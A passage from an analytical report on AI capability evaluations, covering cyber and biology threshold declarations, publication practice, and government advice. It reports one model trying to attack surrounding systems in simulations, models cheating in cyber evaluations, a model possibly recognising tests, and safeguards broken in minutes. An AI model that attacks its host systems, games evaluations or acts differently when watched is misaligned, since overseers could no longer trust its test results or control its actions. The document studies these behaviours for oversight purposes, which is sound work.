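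One lucky run can still trigger the rule, though. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the exact interval they specify, a single success always meets that requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten. The rule is also likely to miss a model with a 5% success rate, because such a model will more often than not fail all ten attempts.

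Two models had also already crossed the threshold when it was proposed, and Anterola and colleagues say the current policy question concerns higher levels, such as unaided attacks on hardened targets. They give no number for biology. A biological attack would require a series of steps, some of which depend on information and others on materials or manual skill. If three steps have success rates of 50%, 10% and 10%, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5%, and perfect advice on the first step would only double it. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on the practical steps to set a defensible threshold, so their model is more useful for showing which measurements are missing.

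### OpenAI's declaration on Astra

The best-documented threshold decision so far concerns GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a "High" model before deployment. For a "Critical" model, it must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company tightened security, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to do so.

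A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. In a separate test on 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

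This is strong evidence of skill at exploiting well-protected software. It is weaker evidence about "many" critical systems, because the examples come from browsers and an operating system, and OpenAI doesn't define how many is enough. The Institute's later Zero Energy test supports the second condition, but only for a small network where nobody responded to the attack. OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about declaring the threshold met, since that brought delays and extra controls. But the declaration also advertised how capable Astra was, so we can't judge from the company's incentives whether the threshold was met.

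The decision to release Astra depended on a second judgement, that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did, though this could be partly because Astra recognised the test.

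OpenAI didn't publish a figure for how much remaining risk would have been too much. It defined the capability threshold in some detail but left the acceptable-deployment threshold, which decided whether customers got the model, largely to its own judgement. The declaration led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release, and to initially limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

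### Anthropic's declaration on research acceleration

Anthropic's most recent declaration came on 10 November 2026, when it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on a test of any particular model or on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration.

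Companies now use "reaching a threshold" for at least three different situations:

| Declaration | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and biological and chemical weapons, May 2025 | Precaution, with the decision provisional |
| OpenAI on GPT-5 and biology, 2025 | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| OpenAI on Astra and cyber capability, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule it out |
| OpenAI on Astra and cyber capability, 1 September 2026 | Test results and expert assessment |
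| Anthropic on accelerated research, 10 November 2026 | Expected progress |

A monitoring report that simply counted five crossings would mix caution, measurement and forecasting. It should record the basis beside each one.

Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because faster research could shorten the time for preparing safeguards, and a company that waits for proof may start too late. Measurement is also slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and still left too much uncertainty to settle whether the pace of progress had doubled.

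However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can rerun a benchmark. A company could declare a threshold met early to appear responsible, or put it off by forecasting slower progress, and the public evidence might look the same either way. Anterola and colleagues propose an observable alternative for automated research. Testers would measure AI progress, estimate its earlier trend and check whether a new model breaks from it. If scores on a capability scale had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 15 in nine months, the new rate would be 20 points a year, double the old one. But this test detects an acceleration only after it has begun, and doesn't show whether AI or a larger computing budget caused it.

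Anthropic could publish the forecast behind the declaration, with a quantity, a date and a range. It would keep the benefit of early warning, and readers of its later risk reports could check its judgement by comparing the forecast with what happened.

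## Publishing the findings

After testing and analysis, the publisher decides who sees the results first, what to leave out, whether to name the models, how often and in what forms to report, and how to correct mistakes. These decisions matter because most people learn about a finding from a press release or a headline and never open the report.

### Who sees the results first

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute gave most of its results to officials and AI companies. A company that hears about a weakness privately can fix it before attackers find out, and officials can act on a result that is too sensitive to publish. The government's *AI Security Institute* factsheet (2025) also lists national security partners and international counterparts among those who use the findings.

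In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published a report that brought together a selection of its test results from two years, in aggregated form. It said it was reporting publicly because its tests had shown an extraordinary pace of development, which it believed the public needed to understand. It had already published results for individual models, including those from joint tests with its American counterpart in late 2024.

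Some people still see results before they are published. The Institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range on 13 November 2026 and published the result 18 days later. According to Constantin, OpenAI had launched the model about two weeks before publication. Businesses that adopted it at launch could therefore see OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating, but not the government's test result.

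A report should state who saw a draft, when they saw it and whether they could ask for changes. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, and it takes only a few sentences.

### What to withhold

The AI Security Institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which makes the tests harder to check. Outsiders can't see whether the answer key has errors or whether a task has a shortcut that its designers missed. The Institute itself disclosed the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, and readers of private test results have to rely on the tester to disclose such mistakes.

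A publisher can often leave out the dangerous details and still explain what a test measures. In its account of the plasmid tasks, for instance, the AI Security Institute says that the model had to identify and retrieve the DNA fragments of a virus, but it doesn't name the virus or the fragments. The Institute has also released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for testing agents on cyber tasks, so other teams can examine how the framework runs a test even though they can't see the Institute's most sensitive tasks.

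To allow more checking, the publisher could also let vetted specialists from another organisation inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and release old tasks once they are no longer useful or dangerous. An exercise built on a software flaw can be released once everyone has patched the flaw, but a task about a virus may never be safe to release, because biological vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can.

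Publishers also leave out whole results. The Institute describes its chemistry and biology findings as a subset, and says it hopes to publish more of its research on laboratory work later. Selection can mislead even when every chart is accurate and each omission may have a good reason. If a publisher ran 20 tests and printed only the eight with the steepest improvement, readers would think models were improving faster than they were. A list of all the tests, with a short reason for each missing result, would reveal nothing dangerous. It should separate results withheld for safety from those removed at a company's request, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the company may have a commercial interest in the omission.

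### Whether to name the models

The Trends Report keeps models anonymous, whereas Concordia AI names them. Anonymity may help keep developers cooperating, since the Institute has no legal right to their unreleased models and companies may share fewer of them if they expect to be embarrassed. It also discourages league tables, in which a gap of two or three points looks like a real difference even when it is smaller than the margin of error. League tables also give companies an incentive to tune their models to the test.

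Security is another reason to leave systems unnamed. The Institute calls the two systems in its safeguards comparison Model A and Model B. Naming the one whose safeguards specialists broke in ten minutes could have directed attackers to it while the weakness could still be exploited.

That comparison also shows the drawbacks of anonymity. A hospital choosing between the two models would want to know which one took ten minutes and which took seven hours, but the models aren't named on the chart. The developer of the weaker model faces no public pressure to improve, because journalists and MPs don't know whom to ask. Anonymity is also incomplete, because a well-informed reader can probably guess some of the record-holders from the release dates on the charts.

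The AI Security Institute's posts suggest that it can name models without losing access. In 2026 it named GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in posts about their cyber skills, and it published less flattering findings about cheating and the July incident. That year it also announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Companies may have negotiated over some of these posts or withheld other models, so naming models may still have drawbacks. But the evidence weakens the claim that developers will cooperate only if they stay anonymous.

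Naming the tested models can mislead readers when a publisher has tested only some companies' models. All three models that AISI tested on Zero Energy are from OpenAI, so a casual reader could conclude that no other company has an equally capable model. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models later, but until then the results can't be used to compare companies.

On balance, it is better to name released models in capability results, and to include error bars and a list of important models that the publisher didn't test. Weaknesses in safeguards call for more caution. A publisher could refer to the affected models by code letters until the developer fixes the weakness or a deadline announced in advance passes, and then name them. The deadline would prevent a slow developer from staying anonymous indefinitely.

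### How often to publish

The common formats differ in how quickly they reach readers and in how easily readers can compare results over time.

| Format | Example | Speed | Comparability | Risk of being out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | AI Security Institute's Trends Report | Slow: at least seven weeks after the release of the newest models covered | Good within an edition, because one team reviews everything together | High, and it grows until the next edition |
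| Quarterly report | Concordia AI's reports | Medium: the 2026 Q1 report came out about two months after the quarter ended | Good while the method stays the same | Moderate |
| Live dashboard | SecureBio's and Gray Swan's websites | Fast: the publisher adds results as they are ready | Good between models tested in the same way, poor over time if old versions disappear | Low for the website, high for copies of its figures |
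| Single-result post | AISI's post on Zero Energy | Fast: 18 days after testing ended | Poor: few models and one question | Low on release, but nobody promises an update |

Publishing more often keeps a report current far better than speeding up its review does. Suppose the review takes two months and the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the Institute estimated in February 2026. On the day of publication, that length is already about 1.3 times the reported figure. Just before the next edition, the newest results in a yearly report are 14 months old, and the length is 7.9 times the reported figure. In a quarterly report they are five months old, and the ratio is 2.1. Cutting the review to one month would lower the yearly report's ratio only to 6.8.

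Some evidence takes more than a quarter to produce, though. The laboratory work in the Active Site trial took eight weeks, before any analysis. A publisher could report automated tests each quarter and studies with human participants once a year, giving the date of the models tested in each.

Another option is to publish a narrow update between full editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covers only technical safeguards and risk management. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) still gave technical feedback, but the limited subject meant they had less to read.

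Dashboards need dated copies of each version. Otherwise, when a publisher changes the scoring, the earlier numbers can disappear from the website, and anyone who quoted them has no source to cite. Dated copies would also have made it easier to tell how much of the severalfold rise in Concordia AI's risk indices came from the new version of its platform.

Single-result posts tend to report surprises, because a laboratory has more reason to write about the first model to solve a range than about the fifth to fail it. Someone who reads only the posts will therefore see the jumps but miss the periods without progress. A full edition can correct this by including the ordinary results. The UK government said in December 2025 that the Trends Report was becoming a regular publication but gave no interval, so a year later readers couldn't tell whether the second edition was late.

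### From the full report to the headlines

The Institute published the Trends Report as a PDF and a web page, along with a blog post on five key findings. The government added a press release and a factsheet. The factsheet explains why the report exists and how officials will use it, but contains no test results. The other versions all include the finding that one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another's, but with different qualifications.

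| Version | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards chapter | Ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another, both for biological misuse; the faster attack used a weakness that was already public | Nothing essential |
| Executive summary | Two models released six months apart, and "certain" categories of request | Biological misuse as the category tested, and the public weakness |
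| Five-findings post | Two models, biological misuse, and a warning that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or a novice could use it | The public weakness |
| Press release | A rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations", described as a 40-fold improvement | The number of models, the category and the public weakness |

The five-findings post is short but keeps most of the qualifications, so brevity doesn't explain why the press release omits qualifications. The press release's phrase "between model generations" turns a comparison of two models into a claim about AI models generally. The government partly corrected this impression by adding that every tested system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies.

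The government changed other findings too in its press release. The Institute wrote that expert-level cyber tasks typically need over ten years of experience, but the government wrote "up to 10 years", which could include someone with two. The government also said that AI was helping people without expertise to succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach, although the Institute's published comparison with people who had no AI covered only writing protocols. The government did keep the important caveat that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

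Outside coverage also varied. The trade association techUK, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), left out the 40-fold figure and reported significant progress for certain systems, particularly against biological misuse, which is closer to the evidence than the press release. techUK also gave a page number for each finding so that readers could check it. Unlike the press release, it mentioned that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber-attacks. That limit was correct in December but out of date by April, so qualifications should be dated as well as findings.

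*UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025) was more pessimistic than the government, which had written of "huge strides" in protection. The Institute measured capabilities mostly by success rates and safeguards by hours of expert effort. These measures don't share a common scale, so the results can't show which is advancing faster.

Coverage of Zero Energy lost different details. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run in its headline, as Constantin's article does, but Constantin's also gives the median time and explains that the Institute had switched off the safeguards. EconoTimes' headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), describes 12 runs of one test as 12 tests. The 12 successes show that the model was reliable on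 one network, but not that its skill was broad, as success on 12 different networks would.

The largest distortion is in Benchmark.pl's headline, *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." It presents a simulated company network as Britain's defences and a model tested without safeguards as a consumer product. The article's description mentions a test environment, but many people read only the headline.

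Publishers can choose which numbers to offer journalists. The Institute published the fastest time, which tends to fall as testers make more runs, while the median stays roughly the same. The median of 15 hours describes a typical run and would still have made a striking headline. Publishers can also put the qualification in the sentence they expect journalists to copy. For the safeguards finding, they could write, "Experts needed seven hours to get biological misuse past one leading model's safeguards, and ten minutes with a known trick for another." The people who ran the tests should approve the final wording of the press release, since they are the most likely to notice changes in meaning, such as "over" becoming "up to".

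### Correcting mistakes

When a report is published in several forms, one mistake can appear in all of them. If the Institute corrected the definition of an apprentice in the Trends Report's executive summary, it would need to change both the web page and the PDF, and already downloaded copies would stay wrong. A revised PDF should have a version number and, if possible, the same page numbers, or references like techUK's will lead to the wrong place.

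Publishers can make small repairs without announcing them. For example, the Institute could replace a link in the Zero Energy post that was meant for the National Cyber Security Centre but pointed to a draft on an internal government system. A changed number, definition or conclusion needs a dated note with the old wording, the new wording and the reason. Government web pages already have an update history for such notes, but the press release's history lists only its original publication, so the "up to 10 years" error has no correction beside it.

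METR handled a harder case well in March 2026 by explaining the fault in its curve-fitting and how far the correction lowered recent time horizons. People who had used the old figures could then judge whether their conclusions still held. If METR had only replaced the numbers on its chart, some readers would have thought the models had become worse.

Publishers also need a rule for faults they discover before publication. The Institute reported the Zero Energy misconfiguration with the result, which was better than hiding the fault or delaying the result for months while it rebuilt the range. Delay would have been the right choice if the fault had made the main conclusion false.

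### From a test result to official advice

The NCSC published its response on 1 December 2026, the same day as the Zero Energy result. It had helped to review the range's design, and the timing suggests that it knew the result in advance. The early access was useful because organisations got advice along with the alarming news, but it also means that the NCSC was not an independent reader of the test.

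According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, an account by an IT company's news desk, the NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It set three priorities:

- Remove internet access from systems that don't need it. Put many of the others behind identity checks or a company's private network, install security updates within hours, and monitor continuously for signs of an attack.
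- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
- Strengthen everything else with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and the removal of unsupported software.

The NCSC warned against treating the test result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government-backed standard for basic protection. It also expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks.

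Zero Energy supports the general warning. Only the two newest of the three models solved the range, so an organisation that last assessed its risks in 2025 did so before AI had these skills. The test gives much weaker support to the NCSC's first priority, protecting outward-facing machines, because the configuration mistake meant the models didn't have to break in through them. The test also had no security team, so the expectation that defenders could detect an attack is the NCSC's own judgement.

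Better evidence for the first priority comes from real attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that a week earlier the NCSC had described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined hacking frameworks designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Removing exposed systems and installing updates quickly are sensible responses to attackers who exploit known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising AI, so regular counts made by a fixed method would be useful.

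Three weeks earlier, officials had sounded less certain. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that vendors were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, with over a thousand patched in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible if attackers were using AI mainly to exploit old vulnerabilities and rarely exploiting newly discovered ones.

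The NCSC also expected open models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Even with a lag of seven months, the upper end of the Institute's July estimate, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in June 2027. The NCSC's "during 2027" allows for a longer lag, which is sensible because open models may take longer than usual to match a sudden jump in ability.

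KBY Technologies also argued that, at a median of $168 per successful run, price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. That is probably right as a warning about 2027, but the figure applies to a model with its safeguards switched off. For now, an attacker would first have to defeat those safeguards or use a weaker open model.

On the whole, the evidence justified the advice, although much of that evidence came from outside the test that prompted the advice. The NCSC acknowledged that its recommendations weren't new, and most would be worthwhile even if Zero Energy overstated what models can do. The main exception is installing updates within hours, because staff have less time to check that an update won't break something. Organisations could limit that risk by updating exposed systems first and testing the updates more fully before installing them elsewhere.

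### A checklist for judging a report

Each question in the table would have helped readers with a problem in a real report, test or declaration.

| Question | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Does each headline give the number of models and the kind of task? | The government's "40-fold improvement" came from two models and one category of misuse |
| Does the report give absolute scores beside comparisons with experts? | "60% better than experts" meant a score of about 61% against 38% |
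| Did the testers keep the budget and scaffold fixed, or rerun older models after changing them? | A higher token limit raised the best models' 80% cyber horizon from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Could a new scoring method explain the change? | Concordia AI announced much higher risk indices less than a month after launching a new version of its platform |
| Are there enough tasks and runs to support the ranking? | Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 runs could have been chance |
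| Did people check transcripts for cheating and faulty tools? | AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations |
| Who could remove material, and why? | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| How old are the newest models, and has the publisher posted anything since? | The Trends Report's finding that models struggled with multi-stage attacks was out of date within four months |
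| Did the test include the step that the conclusion is about? | Zero Energy didn't require models to break in from outside |
| Does a declared threshold rest on a measurement or a forecast? | Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expected from future models |
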